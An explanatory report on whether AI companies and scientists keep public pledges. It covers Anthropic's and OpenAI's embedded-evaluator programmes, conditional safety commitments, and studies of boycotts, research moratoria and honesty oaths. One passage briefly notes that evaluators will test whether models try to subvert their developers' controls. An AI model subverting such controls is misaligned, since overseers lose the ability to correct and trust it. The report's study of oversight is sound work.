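
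UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. METR was then the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

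OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four assessors, each with a limited task:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months.
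- Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to check the alignment of its models after training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

One of the assessors denies that this is what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Its staff were due to start only in early December and stay for six weeks. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce is taking no payment, keeps editorial control of the rest of its report, and will give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

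Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with any employee the company has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

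That reply is reasonable for a pilot, and the assessors will have more time than outsiders had before. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack got six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Anthropic had a month earlier. OpenAI noted that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

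thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that OpenAI connected the programme with the White House accord of 29 September and did not mention Altman's pledge. This matters because the accord is easier to satisfy. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which doesn't require employee-like access. OpenAI may well have kept that promise while falling short of the earlier one.

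In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised more.

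By December 2026, Anthropic had largely delivered what Amodei promised, at least for one evaluator. OpenAI had signed agreements but had not provided the access Altman described. Altman is not known to have set a date, so his promise is unfulfilled but not broken.

Competitors cannot yet learn from either programme whether a laboratory has slowed down. METR's November report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research comes closest, because it concerns pace. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Penalties for failing to slow down are even further off. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. But the state complained of lost control over models, and no law forbids a company from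 developing them quickly.

### Two company promises that depended on conditions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) before OpenAI did. This goes further than a promise to slow down together, because a laboratory that kept it would end the race by helping its rival build the technology first.

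The charter gives an example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Experts disagree widely on such forecasts, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". It names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether a competitor is close enough to success and careful enough to deserve help. This wording would let OpenAI wait a very long time before acting. OpenAI is not known to have declared that any competitor met the condition, so the commitment has been neither kept nor broken.

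Anthropic's promise originally had a condition that was easier to check. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety requirements it had set for them. The promise mostly didn't depend on what competitors did, although the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

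The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the general promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the two games, this means it stopped promising to accept the payoff of 0. The change is understandable if one thinks a careful laboratory that falls behind protects nobody, but competition was the main reason to want such a promise. A company that withdraws it when competition becomes intense gives its rivals little assurance about what it will do next time.

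Anthropic announced the change openly, and nobody has shown that it had first failed to pause when the old policy required it. The revision itself was not a breach, since the company had always been able to amend the policy. Amodei's signature on "Pacing the Frontier" five months later is consistent with the new position, because international tools for pacing would reduce what a company loses by stopping. Anthropic's pause in August also shows that it would still stop some training without having promised to.

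### Why the OpenAI staff's threat worked

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. Three days later, employees published a letter saying they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by the two men. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and reinstated both men. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who was on the board and had helped to remove Altman.

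Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, which met the signatories' main demand in under a week. Three of the four remaining directors left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed, so the signatories did not get everything they had asked for.

The signatories made a specific threat to leave OpenAI, and its directors could predict the result of refusing their demands, because a company that loses nine-tenths of its staff can't train or maintain its models. The signatories gave the timing only as "imminently," but that was soon enough that the board couldn't wait for the anger to pass. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee, so each of them had much less to lose by leaving.

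The employees had an assurance problem of their own. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost a job without changing the board's decision, but 700 employees who left together would have kept most of their colleagues and their work. As the list of names grew, each employee could see how many others were ready to go, and so could the board. Unlike two competing companies, the employees also had little to gain by signing and then secretly defecting.

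OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to threaten to leave. The crisis had put at risk a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion. The board could grant their request at once, without needing a law or a competitor's agreement. By contrast, staff who threatened to leave over safety would usually have to give up money for an aim that their employer couldn't achieve alone.

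The board gave in before anyone had to carry out the threat, so how many would have left is uncertain. Business Insider later reported that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft. The letter used the phrase "may choose to resign" before a firmer sentence about acting imminently. But the directors had to decide without knowing who was bluffing, and even if half the signatories had stayed, OpenAI would have lost hundreds of people.

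"Pacing the Frontier" had more signatories, but they did not say what they would do or by when. They would also struggle to find an equivalent of the Microsoft offer. A researcher who leaves OpenAI to force a slowdown can easily find similar work at Anthropic, Google or Meta, but taking it would strengthen a competitor.

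## How often do scientists keep pledges that can be checked?

Three researchers at the University of Leuven followed up scientists who had promised not to publish with Elsevier. Of those who had published anything since signing, 38% had published with Elsevier at least once. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for the other well-known pledges by scientists, including two by people who work on AI. Two halts to risky biological research appear to have held, but few laboratories could have broken them, and both ended within about a year.

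### The boycott of Elsevier

In 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote a blog post criticising Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, and a campaign called the Cost of Knowledge followed. The campaigners objected to Elsevier's prices, its practice of selling journals in large bundles, and what they saw as attempts to restrict the exchange of information. Nearly 16,000 researchers signed. They could pledge not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to referee for them, or not to do editorial work for them, and over 80% pledged not to publish.

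Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether people kept that promise. They chose chemistry and psychology, which had about 500 signatories each, and compiled each person's publications from sources such as Google Scholar, ResearchGate and laboratory websites. Most recent Elsevier articles give the date on which the journal received them, so the team could usually tell whether the author had signed before submitting. They found that:

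- 23% of the signatories had published with Elsevier after signing.
- 37% had published only with other publishers.
- 19% had apparently published nothing.
- 21% were impossible to identify.

Of the 60 signatories whom the team could identify and who had published something, 23 (38%) broke the promise. Among all signatories in each field, 29% of chemists and 17% of psychologists broke it.

The authors thought 38% was probably too harsh a figure. A minor co-author often has little say in the choice of journal, which the first and last authors usually make, and a few signatories had hedged their promise for this reason. Signatories who published with Elsevier were the first, last or only author in 54% of cases in psychology but 35% in chemistry. If those proportions apply equally to people and to papers, about 9% of the psychologists and 10% of the chemists published with Elsevier when the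 choice was probably theirs. Much of the difference between the fields may therefore come from chemists being minor co-authors more often.

Some signatories may also have broken the pledge by mistake, because Elsevier owns Cell Press, whose journals don't look like its others. Some published in Elsevier journals that anyone can read for free. The wording of the pledge rules this out, but it conflicts much less with a campaign for open research.

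Other errors make the share of people who broke the pledge look too low. The team could not see papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected or were still considering, whose authors had been just as willing to publish there. When an article lacked the necessary dates, the team gave its author the benefit of the doubt, even though it was "often fairly obvious" that the author had abandoned the pledge. Four years is also a short time in a career, so that share would presumably have grown.

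The study also doesn't show how much the signatories changed their behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Elsevier publishes a fifth of the papers in a field, and that a signatory who ignores the pledge when choosing journals publishes five papers in four years. The chance that at least one of the five is with Elsevier is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Compared with that, 38% would suggest considerable restraint. A real comparison would require data on what the signatories published before 2012, or on what similar colleagues who didn't sign published.

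The team did not check the promises about refereeing and editing. Outsiders can hardly check the refereeing promise, because journals usually keep referees' names secret. Editorial boards are public, and the authors report that several academics resigned from Elsevier's boards because of the boycott. The entire board of *Lingua* left and founded a new journal, *Glossa*.

Heyman and colleagues compared the boycott to a social dilemma. As in the prisoner's dilemma between two laboratories, each signatory can gain by breaking the promise while the others keep it. Extrapolating from their sample, they estimated that only about 5,000 researchers were clearly keeping the promise, a number they called "a drop in the ocean".

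### A promise that few could afford to keep

An earlier boycott required much more of its signatories. In late 2000 the founders of the Public Library of Science (PLOS) began circulating an open letter about free access to research. Its signatories promised that from September 2001 they would "publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to" only certain journals, according to PLOS's *Early History*. To qualify, a journal had to let public online libraries distribute its research articles without restriction within six months of publication.

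Hagan (2001), in *PLoS plans to publish its own journals*, gave the total as 27,095 on 5 September, with another 110 signing over the next day. Doyle (2004), who worked for PLOS, wrote that more than 30,000 had signed by the end of that month. That figure may be slightly too high, because Russo, in *New Adventures in Science Publishing*, reported just over 28,000 after the deadline.

Few publishers met the conditions. A biologist who kept the promise strictly would have had almost nowhere to publish, which could end a young scientist's career. Knight (2001) reported that the organisers admitted too few journals had complied for the boycott to take full effect. The organisers suggested that, if necessary, supporters should publish in the journals that came closest to meeting the conditions.

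The pledge contained no such exception, so a signatory who published in a journal that did not qualify still broke it as written. But accusing someone of bad faith for following the organisers' own advice would be unfair. The advice also made compliance much harder to measure, because people can disagree about which journal comes closest.

Nobody seems to have counted what the signatories did. The commentator Stephen Downes summarised an article which concluded that the boycott had produced "little in the way of changed behaviours", but he gives no figures. PLOS turned to launching its own journals, which it described as a major new effort in its August 2001 letter to signatories. Downes notes that PLOS had planned the journals all along, so they may not have been a response to the boycott's failure.

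### AI researchers and *Nature Machine Intelligence*

In April 2018, machine-learning researchers began a boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that Springer Nature planned to launch in January 2019 and charge readers to access. The signatories said they "will not submit to, review, or edit for this new journal", as quoted by Techdirt. More than 2,500 people had signed by 9 May, according to Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018), and about 3,000 by 15 May, according to a count relayed by Price (2018) in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*.

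Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had joined a group resignation over access to research in 2001, coordinated the boycott. He wanted to make research easier for scientists with little money. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reports that the signatories objected to journals that charge either authors or readers, and said they would welcome new ones that charged neither.

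Most of them gave up very little by making this promise. Times Higher Education reported that "virtually all" publication outlets in the field were already open, so a machine-learning researcher could carry on as before. Someone who applies AI to biology or physics gave up more, since the Nature name is prestigious in those fields. The promise could also become harder to keep. The journal had no prestige before it launched, but someone who signed in 2018 might find by 2023 that a student needed a paper in it to get a job.

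No one has published a count of how many signatories later wrote for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The journal has published since its launch, but most of the world's AI researchers never signed, so this is not evidence that the signatories broke their word. Anyone could compare the list of signatories with the journal's authors, though they would have to deal with common names and co-authors. Co-authors are a bigger problem here than in the Elsevier study because these signatories promised not to "submit", and one whose colleague sent in the paper could argue that they hadn't. It would again be almost impossible to check whether signatories reviewed for the journal.

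### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", offered universities a great deal of research money. In the summer of 1985 four physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

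By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to boycott research for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signatories included 57% of the faculty in the top 20 US physics departments. *After the Boycott* (Nadis, 1988) gave later totals of more than 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the British departments that the organisers reached had signed a similar pledge by November 1986.

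Nobody seems to have checked these signatories against SDI's contracts. Most of them probably kept the promise, but for many this was easy. James Ionson, who ran the programme's university research, told the Los Angeles Times that "the vast majority" worked in fields irrelevant to SDI. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but his claim is plausible for, say, a theorist who studied black holes and would have lost no funding by refusing SDI money.

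Scientists in government and industrial laboratories had more to lose, and their organisers chose to write a letter to Congress instead of a pledge. About 2,100 people signed it. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, explained that laboratory staff do not usually choose who pays for their work, so a promise not to work on SDI "is the same as saying you want to quit your job". This created a selection effect, because the researchers most likely to face a hard choice never made the promise.

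Officials may also have made the pledge easier to keep, since a signatory might never have received an offer to refuse. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, said he was not interested in funding people who spoke out against his department's aims, even for basic research. Another article in the same issue of *Science for the People* as Nadis's reports that the head of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop collaborating with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI.

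Some researchers did give up money to avoid SDI work. Nadis reports that Probstein, a missile expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned down SDI money although other funding was scarce. The computer scientist David Parnas left an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, and the physicist Richard Ruquist gave up a well-paid job at a defence contractor. Nadis doesn't say whether these three had signed the pledge. He chose them because they had refused, so we can't tell from their cases how often signatories broke the pledge.

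Evidence on the other side is equally indirect. In the first months of 1986 the programme received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals, enough to spend its university budget ten times over. Many scientists clearly wanted the money, but possibly none of them had signed the pledge. Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the organisers, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

A signatory could even have taken military money without knowing it. LeRoy, also in *Science for the People*, describes research centres that received defence contracts and passed parts of them to universities. By the time a professor got the work, intermediaries had often rewritten the contract so much that its military origin no longer showed. The Tufts University faculty voted to have a monthly journal list every research project and note any SDI funding, but the list had appeared only once by early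 1988.

The organisers found it hard to keep people's interest. David Wright, another of them, said that scientists went back to their classes and research once the immediacy had gone. They could still have kept the pledge without any effort, because it required them to refuse money but not to keep campaigning.

### Two halts to research

Biologists have twice agreed to stop a kind of experiment that some of them were already doing. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, announced that they would put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Only the 11 signatories made a pledge, and most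 of the scientists who observed the moratorium were not among them.

The technique was new, and relatively few laboratories could use it. No inspector visited them, but researchers in the field knew each other, exchanged materials and competed closely, so a rival would probably have noticed a forbidden experiment. More importantly, academics get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. A company that wanted a product rather than a paper would have had much less reason to worry about being found out.

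The moratorium ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference, after which the 2017 AI principles were named. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to its risks. No breach of the moratorium is widely known, but nobody searched laboratories for one, and the halt lasted only about seven months.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers publicly pledged a 60-day pause in experiments that would make the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible in mammals. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared an accident or an attack. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed, along with the heads of many other laboratories that could have done such work.

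No breach of the pledge is publicly known. Again, few people could have broken it, because the work required rare high-containment laboratories. Many more people were watching this time. Journalists followed the dispute, governments were debating new rules, and the US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams and could have withdrawn its money.

The signatories extended the pause well beyond 60 days and ended it in January 2013. They said researchers should still wait in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States. By then both teams had published the experiments that caused the alarm, so they still got credit for those results, although the pause delayed their next ones.

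### Protein designers and their DNA orders

In March 2024 researchers who use AI to design proteins published ten voluntary commitments. GeekWire compared the process with the 1975 conference, although these signatories did not stop any work. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories from 28 countries within a week. By April 2025 there were 186, including David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for computational protein design.

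Most of the commitments in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) are hard to test. Signatories promise to "support community efforts" against disease outbreaks and to look for "meaningful" risks in their software, and each should carry out the commitments in ways "appropriate for them". The third commitment is more precise. Signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that "demonstrate adherence to industry-standard biosecurity screening practices", which means the suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the DNA order is a sensible place for a check.

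Complying is also fairly easy. A DNA company executive wrote in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that many suppliers belong to a consortium with a common screening protocol. A US government framework, drawn up under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, was also meant to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. Many signatories would probably have used such a supplier without promising anything, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the promise influenced them.

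No public audit of the signatories' orders is known. Normally only the laboratory and the supplier see an order, though a university could easily check its own purchasing records. An auditor would also need to know which suppliers actually screen orders. The Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* names companies that say they follow the federal framework, but the Center does not verify this. If a signatory bought from a listed company that screened badly, people could reasonably disagree about whether the company had "demonstrated" its screening practices.

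The signatories promised to review the risks in their field at regular, secure meetings. The *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* built on their commitments in January 2025, and its report recommended more regular contact between scientists and policymakers, as well as screening that can handle AI-designed sequences. One workshop is a start, but it doesn't show that the meetings are regular.

In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that called for a law requiring DNA orders to be screened. The letter appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would cover careless or malicious customers, who are unlikely to have signed the 2024 commitments.

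### How much the cases can show

| Pledge | Who could defect | Cost of keeping it | Duration | Could outsiders see a breach? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI funding, 1985 | About 7,000 US signatories | Low for most, high for a few | Open-ended | Sometimes, from contracts | No count |
| PLOS letter, 2001 | Up to 30,000 signatories | Very high | Open-ended, but relaxed almost at once | Yes for publishing, no for reviewing | No count |
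| Elsevier boycott, 2012 | Nearly 16,000 signatories | Moderate, and repeated with each paper | Open-ended | Yes for publishing, no for refereeing | 38% of those who published broke the promise within four years |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | About 3,000 signatories | Low at first | Open-ended | Yes for publishing, no for reviewing | No count |
| DNA suppliers, 2024 | 186 signatories | Low | Open-ended | Not without purchasing records | No public audit |
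| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | A delay in a competitive field | About seven months | Mainly by rivals | No widely known breach |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 39 signatories and a few other laboratories | A delay, after the main results | About a year | By rivals, funders and perhaps regulators | No publicly known breach |

Scientists may well keep a pledge when few people can break it, the pledge has a foreseeable end and somebody is watching, but these cases are weak evidence for that. The two halts had all three features, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. Both halts were also about safety, and a biologist might take the risk of starting an epidemic more seriously than the price of a journal subscription.

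The evidence also differs. A team looked up hundreds of people one by one in the Elsevier case, but the only evidence that scientists kept to the halts is an absence of reported violations. Without the Elsevier study, that boycott might have looked quite well kept too, because a chemist who breaks such a promise doesn't usually announce it.

Small groups can also look more reliable than they are. Suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance of breaking a pledge in a given year, independently of the others. Ten laboratories would then have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through the year without a breach, while 500 signatories with the same reliability would have about 25 breaches on average. A clean record in a small field therefore doesn't show that its members were more committed. A clean record may still be what matters in practice, since a single escaped virus could do the damage that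 the pause was meant to prevent.

Fame probably also affects which cases people discuss. Biologists and AI researchers still talk about the 1974 moratorium partly because it worked, while a halt that collapsed after two weeks might have been largely forgotten. Seven well-known pledges are not a random sample of the promises scientists have made, so a rate calculated from them would mean very little.

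For the same reason, 38% is not a good estimate of how many signatories of the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge have broken it. Most chemists are tempted to publish with Elsevier several times a year, whereas few AI researchers are ever offered work building a weapon. The pledge to refuse SDI money is a closer parallel, since most signatories gave up little by avoiding one kind of military work, but nobody counted how many kept it.

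## Does making a public pledge change what people do?

Promises change behaviour in experiments, but usually by only a few percentage points. People who choose to make a pledge often behave very differently from people who don't, but much of that difference can exist before anyone signs. No known experiment has tested the pledges of AI researchers. The existing experiments mostly involve small stakes, short delays and acts that participants controlled themselves.

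### The selection effect

People who already intend to do something are more likely to pledge to do it, so comparing signers with non-signers can overstate a pledge's effect. Suppose 60% of signers do what they promised, and 30% of non-signers do the same thing. If 55% of the signers would have done it without signing, the pledge raised their rate by only 5 points. The other 25 points of the 30-point gap are a selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before anyone signed.

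Nobody can observe the 55% directly, because the same person can't both sign and not sign. Researchers can estimate it by randomly choosing whom to ask for a pledge, so that the people they ask resemble the others on average. They can also match signatories with non-signatories who were similar beforehand, but only on traits that somebody recorded.

A randomized trial measures the effect of asking people to pledge, which is smaller than the effect of pledging because some people decline. If half of those asked sign, and signing makes them 5 percentage points more likely to do what they pledged, the rate across everyone asked rises by only 2.5 points.

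### Promising to give a book

Psychologists have long thought that people try to act consistently with their commitments. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) write that someone who has pledged part of their income to charity is more likely to give when they have the chance. They add that campaigns based on this idea have had a lot of success in marketing, conservation and charity work.

In *Commitment and Behavior Change*, Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) combined the results of studies in which people committed to behaviour that helps the environment. They described the results as mixed, but found that commitments worked overall, especially in combination with other methods. Such combinations are hard to interpret, because a household that promises to save energy and also gets advice on how to do it may be responding mostly to the advice.

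Cotterill, John and Richardson (2013), in *The Impact of a Pledge Request and the Promise of Publicity*, tried to separate the effect of a pledge from the effect of publicity. They wrote to 12,000 households in Manchester, asking each to donate a book for school libraries in South Africa, and divided the households at random into three groups:

- In the control group, which got only the request, 7.3% of households gave a book.
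- In the second group, which was also asked to pledge a book in advance, 8.2% gave one.
- In the third group, which was asked for a pledge and told that a list of donors would go on display locally, 8.9% gave one.

The pledge request alone raised the share of households that donated by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The pledge request and publicity together raised it by 1.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance but amounts to only about one more donor for every 62 households contacted. The researchers did not test publicity without a pledge request, so publicity alone might have worked just as well.

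Whether a household gave a book depended more on its neighbourhood than on the letter. John reports that 11.4% of households gave a book in the less deprived of the two areas and 4.8% in the other. If a charity had asked for pledges only in the less deprived area and then compared the two, it would have seen a difference about four times as large as the one measured in the trial.

The list on display named the people who had given a book, not those who had promised one. By contrast, organisers of open letters usually publish people's names when they sign, but nothing about what the signatories do later.

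### Can signing replace acting?

This difference matters because some psychologists have found that people do less once they have received public credit. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) studied token gestures of support, such as wearing a ribbon, signing a petition or joining a Facebook group. People who made the gesture privately later gave more substantial help than people who made it publicly. The researchers proposed that a public gesture already satisfies the wish to look good, whereas a private one leaves people wanting to act on their values.

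Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) found something similar in four experiments on intentions connected with a person's identity, such as a law student's intention to read law journals regularly. Students worked less hard to carry out an intention if other people had noticed it. The attention seems to have made them feel closer to being lawyers.

An older experiment had the opposite result. In 1966 Freedman and Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with nearly half of those a different researcher had first asked to sign a petition. Later experiments on small first requests have generally found much smaller effects, but they don't suggest that signing something usually makes people do less.

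These studies are more relevant to petitions than to promises to abstain. Someone who signs a letter about AI risk might feel they have done their part and not write to a legislator. It is harder to see how someone could feel they have refused enough weapons work. But a person publicly credited with opposing weapons might look less closely at an ambiguous project, though nobody has tested this.

### Honesty oaths

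Economists and psychologists have run many more experiments on honesty oaths, in which people promise to tell the truth shortly before they have a chance to lie for money. The largest is Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, published as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned a little money in a sorting task and reported their income. The researchers took 35% of the reported income as a tax, which went to the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by reporting less. The researchers knew what participants had really earned.

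Each participant took one of 21 oaths or none, at random. People with no oath paid 82.3% of the tax they owed, and people with an oath paid 86.2% on average. Ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect, but the wording seems to have mattered:

| Oath | Share of tax paid |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| To earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% |
| On the participant's honour | 84.5% |
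| To be honest in the study | 85.0% |
| Acknowledging that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% |
| To be honest about income from the sorting task | 89.7% |

The oath about the sorting task named the exact act, and 18.5% of people who took it lied, compared with 31.3% of those who took no oath. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated its effect at 8.5 points, or 7.4 after they adjusted for the best of 21 results being likely to owe something to luck. This is some evidence that a specific promise works better than an appeal to character, but it isn't strong, because no oath did significantly better than the study's plain promise to be honest after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They also didn't test the same sentences without a promise, so the reminder that misreporting is forbidden might have reduced lying by itself.

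People are also poor at guessing which promises will work. The researchers asked behavioural scientists, finance workers and members of the public to predict the results, and none of the groups picked the most effective oath. The organisers of an AI pledge may be no better at predicting which wording will work.

Other studies have also found a small average effect. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 results that gave an average effect of *d* = 0.27, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who took the oath would be more honest about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if oaths did nothing. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The lowest estimate after correcting for this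 was 0.14, which reduces the 58% to about 54%.

A later set of experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, reported an effect of 0.13, although the oath increased dishonesty in one experiment. Studies outside the laboratory, on taxes, insurance and exams, have had mixed or null results.

How well an oath works may also depend on the type of lie. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 41% of the messages that future managers sent in a game were dishonest when they could sign an oath, compared with 56% when they could not, a difference that might be due to chance. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. A pledge might likewise do less to restrain someone, such as the head of an AI laboratory, who believes that breaking it would leave everyone better off.

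### The signature at the top of the form

A 2012 result in this field attracted a lot of attention but turned out to be wrong. Five researchers reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence came from two small laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Governments spent time and effort applying the idea.

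*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that six new studies with 5,794 participants, including a repeat of one of the original experiments, found no effect. All five original researchers were co-authors. The paper also reports that, before the insurance field study began, the average car in one group had already been driven about 15,000 miles more than the average car in the other, which shouldn't have happened if the insurer had divided its customers at random.

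In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural science research, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September, according to Many Co-Authors (2023), a site where researchers report the sources of data in their joint papers.

Kristal and colleagues mainly compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom, and explicitly made no claim about oaths in general, so the retraction doesn't show that signatures are useless. But anyone who cites the 2012 paper as evidence that signing makes people honest is relying on a result that its own authors could not reproduce.

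### How quickly a promise fades

In the tax game, an oath worked slightly better when people took it just before reporting their income than when they took it before earning it, although both happened in the same session. Most of the evidence covering several years comes from American teenagers who pledged not to have sex before marriage. A Christian organisation created this pledge in 1993, and by 1995 about 13% of American adolescents said they had made such a pledge.

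Virginity pledges at first seemed to work well. Associated Press' *Virginity Pledgers Delay Sex* (2001) reported on a study by the sociologists Peter Bearman and Hannah Brückner. About half of the pledgers were still virgins at around 20, while half of the other teenagers had had sex by 17. Bearman put the average delay at 18 months, less than this three-year gap, presumably because the study adjusted for some of the differences between the two groups. He called the delay "a pure pledge effect".

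Bearman and Brückner also found that the pledge delayed sex only where some teenagers, but not too many, had made it. They thought the pledge worked by giving teenagers a distinctive identity, which would mean little if nearly everyone pledged. If the same is true of scientists, collecting more signatures could eventually make each one less binding. AI researchers' pledges are probably far from that point, since most people in the field have not signed any given one.

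In *Patient Teenagers?*, Rosenbaum doubted that these adjustments had removed the selection effect. She started with 3,440 people aged 15 or older who had neither had sex nor made the pledge. A year later, 289 of them said they had pledged. Even before pledging, these 289 were very different from the rest. For instance, 64% went to church at least weekly, compared with 36% of the others, and they were much more likely to expect to feel guilty about sex. She therefore compared them with 645 non-pledgers who had been similar on 128 recorded factors, including religion and attitudes to sex.

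Five years after some young people pledged to abstain from sex before marriage, 53% of them and 57% of matched non-pledgers had had premarital sex, a difference that could be due to chance. Among unmarried people who had had sex, 24% of pledgers always used condoms, compared with 34% of non-pledgers. The pledge may therefore have made people who broke it less likely to use condoms consistently.

The study doesn't rule out an effect from the pledge. The true rate of premarital sex among the pledgers could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points lower to 3 points higher than among the matched non-pledgers, a range that includes the 5-point effect in the invented example. About 9% of the matched non-pledgers later said they had made the pledge, which would hide part of any effect, but pledgers may have been less willing to admit to having had sex, which would exaggerate it.

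By then 82% of the pledgers denied ever having pledged. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, described an earlier analysis in which more than half of teenage pledgers denied having pledged at the next survey, about a year later. Some may have forgotten, and others may have been unwilling to admit to a promise they had broken or no longer believed in.

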